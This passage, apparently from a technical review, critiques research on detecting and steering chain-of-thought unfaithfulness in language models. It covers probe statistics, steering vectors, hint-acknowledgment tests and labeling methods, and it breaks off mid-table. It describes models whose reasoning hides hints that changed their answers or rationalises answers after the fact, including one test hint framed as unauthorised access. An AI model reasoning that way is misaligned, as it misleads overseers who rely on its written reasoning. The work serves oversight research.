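To build a faithfulness vector, the researchers feed the model the question, its answer and its explanation, and record the activations at the final token. The vector at each layer is the difference between the mean activations for faithful and unfaithful explanations. For the classification tasks, they use only explanations that scored exactly 0 or 1, and average the vectors over the predicted classes so that the result doesn't just encode the subject of the article. An explanation counts as faithful if most of the layers after the fifth classify it as faithful. This majority vote avoids picking the best layer on the test data, which inflated Nguyen and colleagues' scores.

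Across models and tasks, the probes had F1 scores between 61.1 and 74.5%. F1 combines precision, the share of explanations flagged as faithful that really are, with recall, the share of faithful explanations that the probe flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unlike AUROC, F1 has no fixed chance level. With equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful explanations, random guessing scores 50%, but a classifier that labels every explanation faithful scores 66.7%. Some versions of F1 average the scores for both classes, which gives the same classifier 33.3%. The researchers don't specify which version they used or whether they tested on held-out examples, so the lowest scores may be no better than a trivial baseline.

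They also tested whether a vector from one task could detect unfaithfulness in another. The cosines in the table are the largest across the layers of the 27B model where the probes worked reasonably well.

| Trained on → tested on | Cosine, 27B | F1, 2B | F1, 9B | F1, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop → news | 0.28 | 52.2% | 47.2% | 61.3% |
| Two-hop → legal | −0.37 | 56.1% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| News → legal | 0.49 | 45.3% | 42.2% | 63.1% |

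The two smaller models show little sign of a general faithfulness direction. In the largest, the news vector partly aligns with each of the others, but the two-hop and legal vectors point in partly opposite directions. This fits task-specific directions better than a single faithfulness direction. But it isn't evidence that models encode metacognition differently from other properties, since probes for deceptive intent also fail or reverse between datasets.

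### Faithfulness, hallucination and deceptiveness

If models encode faithfulness the same way as first-order properties, the faithfulness vector might overlap with the vectors for those properties. The researchers compared it with established vectors for hallucination and deceptiveness, expecting negative cosines because both involve misrepresenting something. In the 27B model, the cosines with hallucination were −0.28 for two-hop questions, −0.32 for news and −0.38 for legal clauses. The cosines with deceptiveness were −0.20 for two-hop questions and −0.19 for news, but +0.21 for legal clauses.

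All of these are significant at the 1% level according to *NeuroFaith*, but their significance depends on how similar unrelated vectors would be. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size. Ying and colleagues found that activations in a Llama model varied mostly along fewer than 100 dimensions. If the same is true of Gemma, cosines of 0.1 between unrelated vectors would be common, and the largest over many layers could easily be higher. The deceptiveness results are small and inconsistent in sign, so I wouldn't read much into them. The hallucination results are more convincing because all three have the expected sign. Still, with a cosine of −0.38, the hallucination direction accounts for only about 14% of the faithfulness vector's squared length.

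There is also a less interesting reason for the overlap. Explanations that score as unfaithful are more often factually wrong, so the vector may partly encode truth. The researchers sorted the two-hop explanations by whether they were faithful and whether they named the right bridge. Averaging their figures for the 27B model's correct and incorrect answers gives these shares:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
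|---|---|---|
| Names the right bridge | 52.8% | 13.9% |
| Doesn't name the right bridge | 11.8% | 21.6% |

About 82% of the faithful explanations name the right bridge, compared with 39% of the unfaithful ones. A probe that perfectly detected whether an explanation names the right bridge, and nothing else, would have an F1 for faithfulness of about 80% on this mixture, or 74% if half the examples were faithful. The highest F1 of any probe, across all models and tasks, was 74.5%.

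This calculation shows that the faithfulness probes could have reached their scores without any information about the model's reasoning. It doesn't establish that they were detecting truth, because a real truth probe would make some mistakes. A better test would use only explanations that name the right bridge, and check whether a probe can distinguish those that match the decoded activations from those that don't. Until someone runs this test, the overlap with hallucination is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The overlap may show that the labels partly track truth, a first-order property, without showing how the model encodes faithfulness itself.

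### What steering changed

The researchers steered the three Gemma models on two-hop questions by adding the faithfulness vector at the layers where its F1 was above 60%. This made 11.1% of unfaithful explanations faithful in the 2B model, 8.7% in the 9B and 11.0% in the 27B. Subtracting the hallucination vector converted almost as many (10.0%, 8.5% and 9.2%), while subtracting the deceptiveness vector converted only 4.2%, 4.5% and 3.9%.

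These percentages count only explanations that started out unfaithful. Any disturbance that changes the model's explanations will make some of them faithful by chance, and the researchers didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same length. The deceptiveness vector, which is less relevant, provides a rough comparison and suggests that the other two have some real effect.

Steering helped most in cases like Carol Chomsky's, where the answer is correct and the right bridge is decodable but the explanation doesn't name it. The faithfulness vector fixed 39.5, 57.8 and 40.4% of these cases in the three models, in order of size. For example, the steered explanation correctly names Noam as Carol Chomsky's husband. But such cases make up only 3 to 6% of correct answers. In the 27B model, subtracting the hallucination vector fixed more of them (48.9%) than the faithfulness vector did.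 Since the decoded bridge is also the true one in these cases, a vector that only makes explanations more accurate would also raise the faithfulness score.

Some explanations of correct answers already named the right bridge but scored 0 because Patchscopes hadn't found it. With the vector, only 1.1 to 2.0% of these were then scored as faithful. They still named the right bridge afterwards, so these few conversions must have come from changes in the decoded descriptions or noise in the matching, rather than from changes in the explanations.

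### Is the result circular?

The probe doesn't read the same numbers that produced the label, so the simplest version of the circularity objection doesn't apply. For two-hop questions, the label depends on activations at a token inside the question, while the probe reads the final token of the explanation. The label also depends on whether the decoded bridge matches the one the explanation names. The earlier toy model showed that a linear probe can read two variables perfectly and still be unable to tell whether they match. If the labels had been trivially recoverable, the F1 scores should also have been much closer to 100%.

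A probe could be predicting where Patchscopes tends to fail, and this is harder to rule out. The label partly depends on whether Patchscopes works for a given question, which could vary with the question's topic or how famous the people are. Information about the topic is probably still present at the end of the explanation, where a probe could use it. The labels can also differ greatly between datasets. On Socrates, another set of two-hop questions, the 27B model named the right bridge in 72.8% of its explanations for correct answers, but only 27.3% of those explanations scored as faithful. The model may have relied on shortcuts there, or Patchscopes may have had more trouble with the questions.

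The classification labels have a similar weakness. If removing "companies" rarely lowers the probability of the "world" category, explanations that cite companies for that category will nearly always score badly. The researchers present this pattern as a sign that their method works, since companies are an odd reason to file an article under world news. But it also means a probe could predict the label from the words in the explanation. Averaging over predicted classes doesn't prevent this, because the concepts still differ within each class.

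Several checks in *NeuroFaith* test how stable the labels are. When Phi-4 replaced Qwen as the model that extracts the bridges, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.87 to 0.91. Decoding a single activation instead of the full set changed the faithfulness scores by only about 10%. These results make random error less likely, but the labels could still be circular.

The transfer results are more direct evidence against the objection. The two-hop labels come from Patchscopes and the news labels from removing concepts, so a quirk of either method can't easily explain why a vector trained on one set of labels predicts the other. But transfer worked only in the 27B model, with an F1 of 61.3%, which could be below the score of a classifier that labels every explanation faithful.

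The researchers also tested the two-hop labels against the model's behaviour. They took questions the model had answered incorrectly and supplied the first fact, for instance that Ingmar Bergman directed the film *Persona*. This should help more if the original explanation named the wrong bridge than if it named the right one, and the difference should be larger among faithful explanations. They measured this as

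log[(A_f / B_f) / (A_u / B_u)]

where A is the accuracy with the extra fact after a wrong bridge, B the accuracy after a right one, and f and u stand for faithful and unfaithful explanations. A positive value supports the labels. Over this test and two similar ones, eight of the nine values for the three Gemma models were positive, ranging up to 1.18, and the ninth was −0.04. On a smaller set of 352 questions, the labels did better than two older faithfulness measures in six of nine comparisons, although two of their own nine values were negative. The researchers give no margins of error for any of these.

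I find this the best evidence that the labels capture something about how the model reasons, because it depends on answers to new prompts and not on activations. But it doesn't validate the probes, which may have learned only the part of the label that comes from truth or topic. Researchers could check this by testing the same probes on labels that never involved activations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers one candidate, a score for how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

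## Steering models to mention the hints they were given

The labels in *NeuroFaith* came partly from activations, so it is hard to tell what its probes learned. Two studies of hinted questions take their labels from the text instead, by checking whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The earlier study, *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, steered along linear directions in the middle-to-late layers and achieved "monitorability recovery rates" of up to 46%, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors built from text the model hadn't written worked about as well as vectors built from its own responses.

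Nguyen and colleagues then found that such steering reliably increased how often models acknowledged hints in only one of the three models they tested. In that model, a vector built from one kind of hint worked about as well on the other kinds, even though a probe trained on all the hints together was barely better than chance.

### What the 46% counts

The recovery rate is the share of responses unfaithful before steering that become faithful. The collateral effects cover responses that change from faithful to unfaithful. Suppose 100 of 200 responses mention the hint before steering. If 46 of the other 100 start to mention it and 5 of the original 100 stop, the number that mention it rises by 41, or about 0.2 of all 200.

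Nguyen and colleagues report this net change directly:

Δ = (number that start mentioning the cue − number that stop) / number of responses

With steering, about 31 of Gemma-3 12B's responses to 139 GPQA questions with the professor's hint started to mention the professor and about 22 stopped, so Δ was +0.06. But only 45% of the responses had left the professor out before steering, so the 31 that started to mention the professor gave a recovery rate of 49%, slightly above the best figure in the earlier study.

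A recovery rate can be high even if steering merely scrambles the reasoning. The model mentioned the professor in 55% of its unsteered responses. If steering had resampled every response with the same 55% chance of a mention, about 25% of all responses would have started to mention him and 25% would have stopped. In fact, 22% started and 16% stopped. The earlier study's low collateral effects are therefore as important as its 46% recovery rate, because they make scrambling an unlikely explanation.

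### Four hints and four ways to build a vector

Nguyen and colleagues used Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. Their questions came from GPQA, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). Every hint pointed to a wrong option. One was the professor's opinion, another was metadata that listed an answer with an 89% success rate, and a third was grading code that revealed the hinted answer. In the fourth, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, given the hinted answer and left to decide whether to use it.

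The researchers discarded garbled responses but kept questions on which the hint made no difference. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each response mentioned the hint. A response that mentioned the professor and then disagreed with him counted as mentioning the hint.

They built four kinds of steering vector:

- The *contrastive* vector is the difference in average activation between responses that do and don't mention the hint.
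- The *synthetic* vector is computed in the same way from template texts that mention or ignore the hint, so it needs no responses from the model.
- The *specific* optimised vector is found by gradient descent, which adjusts the vector until the model assigns high probability to a text that mentions the particular hint.
- The *generic* optimised vector is found in the same way, but its target text only has the model resolve to consider the hints in the problem.

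The researchers trained a probe for acknowledgment at each layer of every model, for each combination of the four hints and three question sets. They ran steering experiments only for the professor's hint on MMLU and BBH, steering at the layer where the probe did best on the test questions.

### What the probe scores can bear

Probes for acknowledgment scored lowest on GPQA, at 0.61 to 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU and 0.62 to 0.94 on BBH. The gap of at least 0.25 between acknowledgment and the best first-order probes therefore applies to GPQA, and almost disappears in the easiest MMLU case. When the researchers pooled all the hints or all the question sets, the scores fell to about 0.57 to 0.60.

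Small training sets could explain much of the weakness on GPQA. A typical one had about 277 responses, while an activation vector in Gemma-3 12B has 3,840 entries. That imbalance explains the perfect training scores and leads to overfitting. The weights can fit accidental features of the training responses, which adds noise to the scores of new ones.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose that the average activations of two equally common classes differ by δ standard deviations along one direction, and that activations vary by one standard deviation along each of m directions. A difference-in-means probe trained on n examples then separates new examples by about

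s = δ² / √(δ² + 4m/n)

standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The term 4m/n is the accumulated error in the estimated direction. With δ = 2, a probe that knew the true direction would score 0.92. With 277 examples and 3,840 directions, the trained probe would score only 0.64, about what the real probes scored on GPQA.

The result depends heavily on m. If the activations vary appreciably along only 100 directions, the trained probe would score 0.89. Having fewer examples than dimensions makes a faint signal hard to find, but probes can still find a strong one, as results for first-order properties show. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, estimated directions for the sentiment of Yelp reviews from about 1,000 examples. With suitable regularisation, which limits how closely a probe can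 fit chance patterns in its training data, their probes scored at least 0.96.

The pooled probes had up to about 1,100 training examples. If all the hints shared one direction, pooling should have raised the score from 0.64 to about 0.75, by the same calculation. The score instead fell to around 0.6, which suggests that each hint has its own direction.

But the pooled probes also seem to have missed much easier information. Qwen-3.5 9B mentioned the metadata hint in only 41 of 283 training responses (14%), compared with 47% of test responses across all four hints. A probe that only detected which prompts contained metadata, and ranked those responses below the others, would score about 0.66, but the pooled probe for Qwen scored 0.57. A block of metadata should be easy to detect from the activations, so the more likely explanation is that the probe was badly fitted. Its low score is therefore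 weak evidence about how the model encodes acknowledgment.

Choosing the best layer on the test set, by contrast, raises the scores. With about 137 test responses, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05. If a property weren't encoded at all and the layers amounted to ten independent attempts, the best would score about 0.58 on average. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, the best layer was 7, 12, 15 or 41, depending on the hint. This wide spread suggests that chance played a large part in the choice.

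In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) measured how much picking the best-scoring layer inflates a probe's score, using chains of thought that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One of their probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.709 at its best layer, but 0.67 when they chose the layer using only the training data. They also shuffled the labels repeatedly and searched all the layers each time, to see how high the best score could get by chance. A second Llama probe, which had only 26 examples of the rarer class, scored 0.759 but failed this test (p = 0.19).

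It is also unclear what the high MMLU scores mean. The contrastive vectors use activations averaged over the whole response. If the probes do too, a probe for "mentions the professor" reads activations from the words that mention him, and a high score would show only that the model encodes what it has just written. A low score would also be uninformative, because a short mention contributes little to the average over a long response. Reading activations just before the chain of thought begins would avoid this problem.

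### What steering changed

Steering Gemma-3 12B with the contrastive vector and the professor's hint gave these results:

| Questions | Probe AUROC | Started mentioning the hint | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.75 | 29% | 3% | +0.26 |
| BBH | 0.68 | 13% | 3% | +0.10 |
| GPQA | 0.61 | 22% | 16% | +0.06 |

Only the first two changes are clearly above zero, because the GPQA figure has a 90% margin of error of 0.09. The average change across all four hints on GPQA was +0.07, mostly from the unauthorised-access hint (+0.18).

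Steering had little effect on the smaller models. Gemma-3 4B showed almost no change in acknowledgment on any question set, and Qwen showed almost none on MMLU or BBH. On GPQA, Qwen's acknowledgment rose by about 0.05 for the professor and grading-code hints but fell slightly for the other two.

Some inconsistency is normal even when steering ordinary behaviours. Braun and colleagues found that steering shifted between 29 and 43% of samples the wrong way. Their measure is more sensitive, because it counts any shift in the model's preference between two answers, whereas here a response counts only if it gains or loses an explicit mention of the hint.

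Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether steering made the model follow the hints more often, which would raise acknowledgment without making the reasoning more faithful. They counted a hint as used when the model chose the hinted option, a reasonable proxy because 76 to 87% of all the models' errors fell on that option. In Gemma-3 12B, steering barely changed hint use across the four GPQA hints, from 71 to 70%. Hidden cue use, as a share of the answers that followed a hint, fell from 48 to 42%. On MMLU, hidden cue use fell from 31 to 5%, while hint use rose only from 32 to 35%.

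The same MMLU figures imply how often the model mentioned the professor when it did and didn't choose his answer:

| | Chose the hinted option | Chose another option |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 69% | 59% |
| After steering | 95% | 86% |

The rate rose by 26 percentage points in the first group and 27 in the second. If the vector encoded what had influenced the answer, mentions should have risen more when the model followed the hint. The similar rises suggest a general tendency to discuss the hint, whether or not it affected the answer. The added mentions still help readers of the reasoning find out about hints, but they aren't evidence that the model keeps track of why it answered as it did. Leaving out the hint also doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues.

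### Why the vectors transfer

In Gemma-3 12B, a vector's effect depended on the setting where it was tested, and hardly at all on the setting where it was trained. The researchers compared each transferred vector's effect with that of the vector trained in the test setting, and with the transferred vector's own effect in its original setting. For transfers between hints, these correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. For transfers between question sets, they were 0.97 and 0.22. The 0.87 and 0.97 are partly inflated because both effects were calculated from the same test questions and the same unsteered responses. When the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, these correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for question sets.

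The four construction methods also gave nearly the same result. On MMLU, all four vectors raised acknowledgment in Gemma-3 12B by 0.24 to 0.28.

Only some of these vectors had the high cosines expected if they worked because they shared a direction. In Gemma-3 12B, the contrastive vectors for the professor, the metadata and unauthorised access had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. But the grading-code vector had slightly negative cosines with all three. The BBH vector increased acknowledgment on MMLU, although its cosines with the MMLU and GPQA vectors were only 0.04 and 0.15. The optimised vectors were almost exactly at right angles to the contrastive and synthetic ones, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04.

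There are also reasons to be cautious about the high cosines. The researchers compared vectors from different layers, in one case layers 15 and 41. In Gemma-3 4B, two of the contrastive vectors had a cosine of −0.84, so if both encoded acknowledgment, they would push it in opposite directions. As with the *NeuroFaith* vectors, large cosines of either sign could arise by chance if the activations vary mostly along a few directions.

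A low cosine between two vectors doesn't show that they have different effects, either. Suppose only one direction affects whether the model mentions the hint, and two vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.2 with it. Adding either vector shifts the model's activations equally far along that direction, but if the rest of the two vectors is orthogonal, their cosine with each other is only 0.04.

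Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general version of this argument. For a small push, the change in the model's output is approximately

change in output ≈ αJv

where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each activation entry. Adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 changes the direction of v but not its effect, so many different vectors are equivalent. The researchers tested this on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models. They built one vector from average differences and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting texts differed little on the trait in question.

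That experiment would also find little difference if neither vector had much effect, which is reasonable to suspect because the two vectors supposedly have the same effect despite a cosine of −0.54. It does show that vectors with low cosines and similar effects are not unique to faithfulness.

### A missing control

Another explanation for the transfer is that the vector's direction hardly matters. This would account for why its source made so little difference and why orthogonal vectors did equally well. It would also fit how little the steering strength mattered. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgment rose by 0.28, 0.26 and 0.28 at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and the results on BBH and GPQA were similarly flat.

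Nguyen and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to steer with a random vector of the same length. Random vectors can also push models towards the intended behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" and looked at wrong answers that the models were unsure of. Random vectors turned 7, 9 and 1% of these into admissions of ignorance, compared with 44, 30 and 18% for the real vectors. In a small steering test on Llama, Angdembay and colleagues found that their faithfulness direction changed the outcome in 22% of cases and a random one in 8%. The real vectors had larger effects than the random ones in both studies, but part of the apparent effect would have occurred with a random vector too.

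The pushes in Gemma also seem to have been very small. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the activations in the middle of Gemma-3 12B have an average variance of 4,000 to 7,000 per dimension, even among texts of the same class. A typical activation vector therefore lies roughly 4,000 to 5,000 units from its class average, about a thousand times the length of the standard steering vector. The comparison is rough, because Nguyen and colleagues mostly steered at other layers and used different texts. A small push could still matter if most of that variance lies along a few directions and the steering vector points in a different one.

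On MMLU, 29% of responses started to mention the hint and only 3% stopped, a shift that undirected scrambling can't explain. Steering with a random vector, and with a vector of length zero, would show whether the shift came from the direction of the steering vector, any small disturbance, or some other difference between the steered and unsteered runs.

### Why a good probe need not steer well

Even a real relationship between probe scores and steering effects on GPQA would be very hard to see, because the twelve AUROCs (four hints in three models) all lie between 0.61 and 0.70, and each has a standard error of about 0.05. In Gemma-3 12B, for example, the grading-code hint had the highest AUROC, 0.66, but the smallest steering effect, +0.01. Such mismatches are therefore only weak evidence that models encode acknowledgment without using it.

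Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the opposite in a wider range of behaviours. Across 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues measured separation along the direction of a trained probe instead, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

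The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose the means of two classes differ by one unit in the first of two coordinates and are equal in the second. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.9. A probe along the difference in means, (1, 0), has an AUROC of 0.76. A probe along (1, −0.9) uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first, which raises the AUROC to 0.95. But if only the first coordinate affects the model's behaviour, part of a push along the second probe's direction has no effect.

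Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and sentiment with a family of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages, Σ describes the variation within each class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, w points along the difference in means. When it is small, w makes more use of correlations to cancel noise. The researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

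In all three models, the best probe scored between 0.96 and 0.98, while the difference in means scored 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, though, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference in means. The best directions for steering truth and sentiment were closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A gap between decoding and steering is therefore normal for first-order properties, so finding one for cue acknowledgment is not evidence that models encode metacognition differently.

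### Which readings survive

The MMLU probe scores suggest that models do encode cue acknowledgment, though probes that read activations before the model starts writing would test this better. It remains entirely possible that models don't encode faithfulness itself. The steered model mentioned more hints whether or not it had followed them, so it didn't need a record of what caused its answer.

These results give little support to the non-linear reading. If acknowledgment depended on a combination of two variables, as in the earlier toy model, a fixed vector should push about as many responses the wrong way as the right way. The GPQA results somewhat fit this pattern, but the MMLU results don't. Angdembay and colleagues found that a small neural network did no better than a linear probe at detecting unfaithful reasoning in Llama.

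Evidence for the task-specific interpretation is mixed. Pooling the hints lowered the probe scores, which supports it, but the vectors transferred freely, which counts against it. Neither result settles the question, because the pooled probes apparently missed easy information and the transfer experiment had no random control. The probes in Angdembay and colleagues' study are better evidence for the interpretation. Those trained on unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers scored only 0.52 to 0.57 on unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers, and probes trained and tested the other way round did no better. However, the samples were too small to rule out a weak shared direction.

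The best evidence that the probed information goes unused comes from Qwen on MMLU, where the acknowledgment probes averaged 0.89 but steering with the professor's hint had almost no effect. A simpler possible explanation is that the push was too weak. The scale of activations varies so much between models that a push of fixed length can be large in one and tiny in another. To rule this out, researchers would need to set the push relative to the size of each model's activations, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

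## Why it is hard to label reasoning as faithful

Probes for faithfulness may score poorly because their labels are poor, regardless of how the model represents faithfulness. Researchers training a truth probe can look up whether Paris is in France, but they have no ground truth for what produced a model's answer. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), every existing metric is therefore only a proxy for faithfulness.

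The proxies differ in what they count as faithful:

| Source of the label | The chain of thought counts as faithful if |
|---|---|
| Hint mention | it mentions the hint that changed the answer |
| Human annotation | expert readers find no sign of rationalisation or broken logic |
| Changes to the text | the answer changes when researchers alter or remove the reasoning |
| Unlearning | the answer changes after the model unlearns one of the steps |
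| Constructed cases | it matches a cause that the researchers already know |

### Whether the text mentions the hint

Different checks for hint mention give different results, even though it looks the easiest of the five to check. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three checks on the same 10,276 responses, in all of which one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4% of the responses. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the responses that matched no pattern, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found acknowledgments in 69.7%.

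The checks disagreed most over sycophancy hints, such as a professor's opinion. The patterns and panel together found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of these responses and Sonnet in 53.9%. The patterns and panel counted 883 responses that Sonnet rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. Random mistakes are very unlikely to produce such an imbalance. Young attributes the gap to the checks measuring different things. The patterns detect any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. A response that mentions the professor's view and then works through the options independently would pass the first check and could fail the second. The choice of check also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first on one and seventh on the other.

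Judges also make plain mistakes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* compared a judge, gpt-oss-20b, with human labels on 100 responses in which a hint had changed the answer. The judge had to identify the responses that explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence. It agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. These rates imply that about 16 responses acknowledged the influence, and that the judge found 5 of them and wrongly flagged 9 others. Always answering "no" would have matched the human labels on about 84 responses.

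### What silence about a hint means

Even with a perfect judge, it would be unclear what it means when a model doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an explanation may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. If so, generating more responses should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. The researchers generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint, counting only responses that gave the hinted answer. With the professor's hint and *k* = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3 4B and below 0.5 for two small Llama models. With hints in metadata, the chance barely rose as *k* increased.

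This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it. That chance would rise with more responses whether the ones that omit the hint were incomplete or misleading. The researchers reply that luck alone would produce similar growth for every type of hint, but even by luck, the curve would be nearly flat for a hint that models almost never mention.

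Their other argument concerns what the silent reasoning does. They measured the probability *p* of the hinted answer while swapping the prompt and the chain of thought separately:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

Here the hinted reasoning is a chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. So reasoning that didn't mention the hint still carried part of the hint's influence to the answer.

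Evidence that the reasoning text sometimes affects the answer doesn't show that the text gives the real reason for it. If a model invents some chemistry in favour of answer B, the invented chemistry also makes B more likely. In one published example, the model reinterprets an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear, which helps it reach the hinted answer but misleads the reader about where that answer came from.

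### What human annotators can see

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts in language-model reasoning to label more than 1,000 chains of thought. Four models had written these in response to questions in logic, factual knowledge, mathematics and biology. The experts first worked independently, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't agree on.

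The annotators' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. But the annotators had already discussed the hard cases and dropped the unresolved ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how often two independent readers would agree.

Agreement between annotators also doesn't make the labels right. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so the annotators looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. They classed about 42% of the unfaithful cases as post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer the model had already chosen, and nearly all the rest as spurious chains, whose steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common specific sign was a skipped step, at 24%. However, a model may compute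 a step without writing it down, and a skilful rationalisation may show no visible sign. A probe trained on these labels could learn to detect gaps in the text, which are a first-order property.

The labels also correlate with whether the answer is right. In the public release of the data, Angdembay and colleagues found that annotators marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Predicting "unfaithful" whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.70. None of the automatic metrics they tested beat this, although GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, reached 0.78. A probe could therefore score about 0.70 on these labels just by detecting wrong answers. The counts in Shen and colleagues' paper imply a weaker link, with 52% of wrong-answer chains and 23% of right-answer chains labeled unfaithful, so how well this shortcut works depends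 on the version of the data.

Angdembay and colleagues then analysed right and wrong answers separately to remove the shortcut. Among wrong answers, no automatic metric did detectably better than chance, and the judge's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.83 among right answers. Unfaithful reasoning may be harder to recognise when the answer is wrong, or the annotators' labels may be less reliable for those answers.

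While doing this, they discovered that the benchmark's documentation had its label codes reversed. Four codes record whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning is faithful. The documentation assigned codes 1 and 2 to right answers and 3 and 4 to wrong ones, but the data used the reverse. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the stored answers with the answer key. They could reproduce the accuracy figures in the benchmark's paper only after swapping the documented codes. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

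The mistake didn't change which chains counted as faithful, so it wouldn't have affected a probe trained on all the data. But anyone who used the documentation to compare right and wrong answers would have swapped the two groups' results. The benchmark also has a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness, which contradicts the codes in about 4% of the cases the codes mark as unfaithful.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

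Another approach avoids human judgement by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced the best-known tests of this kind. One cuts the chain of thought short, another inserts a mistake and lets the model continue from there, and a third replaces the whole text with filler such as dots. These three tests count the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. A fourth paraphrases the opening and has the model write the rest again.

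The LessWrong post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* illustrates the problem with a simple example. Suppose a researcher asks a model which language people mostly speak in Paris, and replaces its reasoning with the claim that everyone in France speaks Italian. If the model still answers "French", it fails the faithfulness test, even though it only rejected a false statement that it never made.

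More generally, the post argues that an answer's dependence on the text is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The text and the answer may come from the same earlier computation, in which case the text is an accurate report but deleting it doesn't change the answer. Conversely, the answer could depend on information hidden in the wording rather than on the argument a reader sees.

FaithCoT-Bench includes a score of this kind, which removes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer *a*:

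score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | full reasoning) − P(a | reasoning without step i)|

where T is the number of steps. Higher scores are supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. When Angdembay and colleagues compared the scores with the human labels, the AUROC was 0.35, so reasoning that people considered unfaithful usually scored higher. Among right answers, the average score was 0.41 for rationalisations and 0.23 for faithful reasoning.

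The researchers' explanation is that a model which can solve the problem fills in the missing step, whereas a model rationalising an answer it wouldn't otherwise reach can't reach it without that step. The score would then measure how much the model needs the text. Because the human labels are also doubtful, the researchers repeated the test on cases where an unacknowledged hint had changed the answer. The AUROC was again below 0.5, at 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen-2.5-7B. This supports their explanation but is only partly independent evidence, because the comparison group consisted of problems the model had solved without a hint, where it should need the text least.

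### Unlearning a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object, in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, that deleting a step from the text leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. They instead train the model to assign that step a lower probability, then ask the question again without any chain of thought. They count the chain of thought as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. They also test the model on other questions from the same dataset and on general knowledge, to check that the training hasn't damaged it more widely.

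If the answer doesn't change, the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have another valid route to the answer, or the reasoning may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of faithful cases as a lower bound. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that the method still reported substantial faithfulness when the model unlearned irrelevant knowledge or scrambled words, so some answers may change because of side effects of the training.

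*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied the unlearning and filler tests to reasoning that didn't mention a hint. These are the results with the professor's hint:

| Model and questions | Faithful by the filler test | Faithful by the unlearning test |
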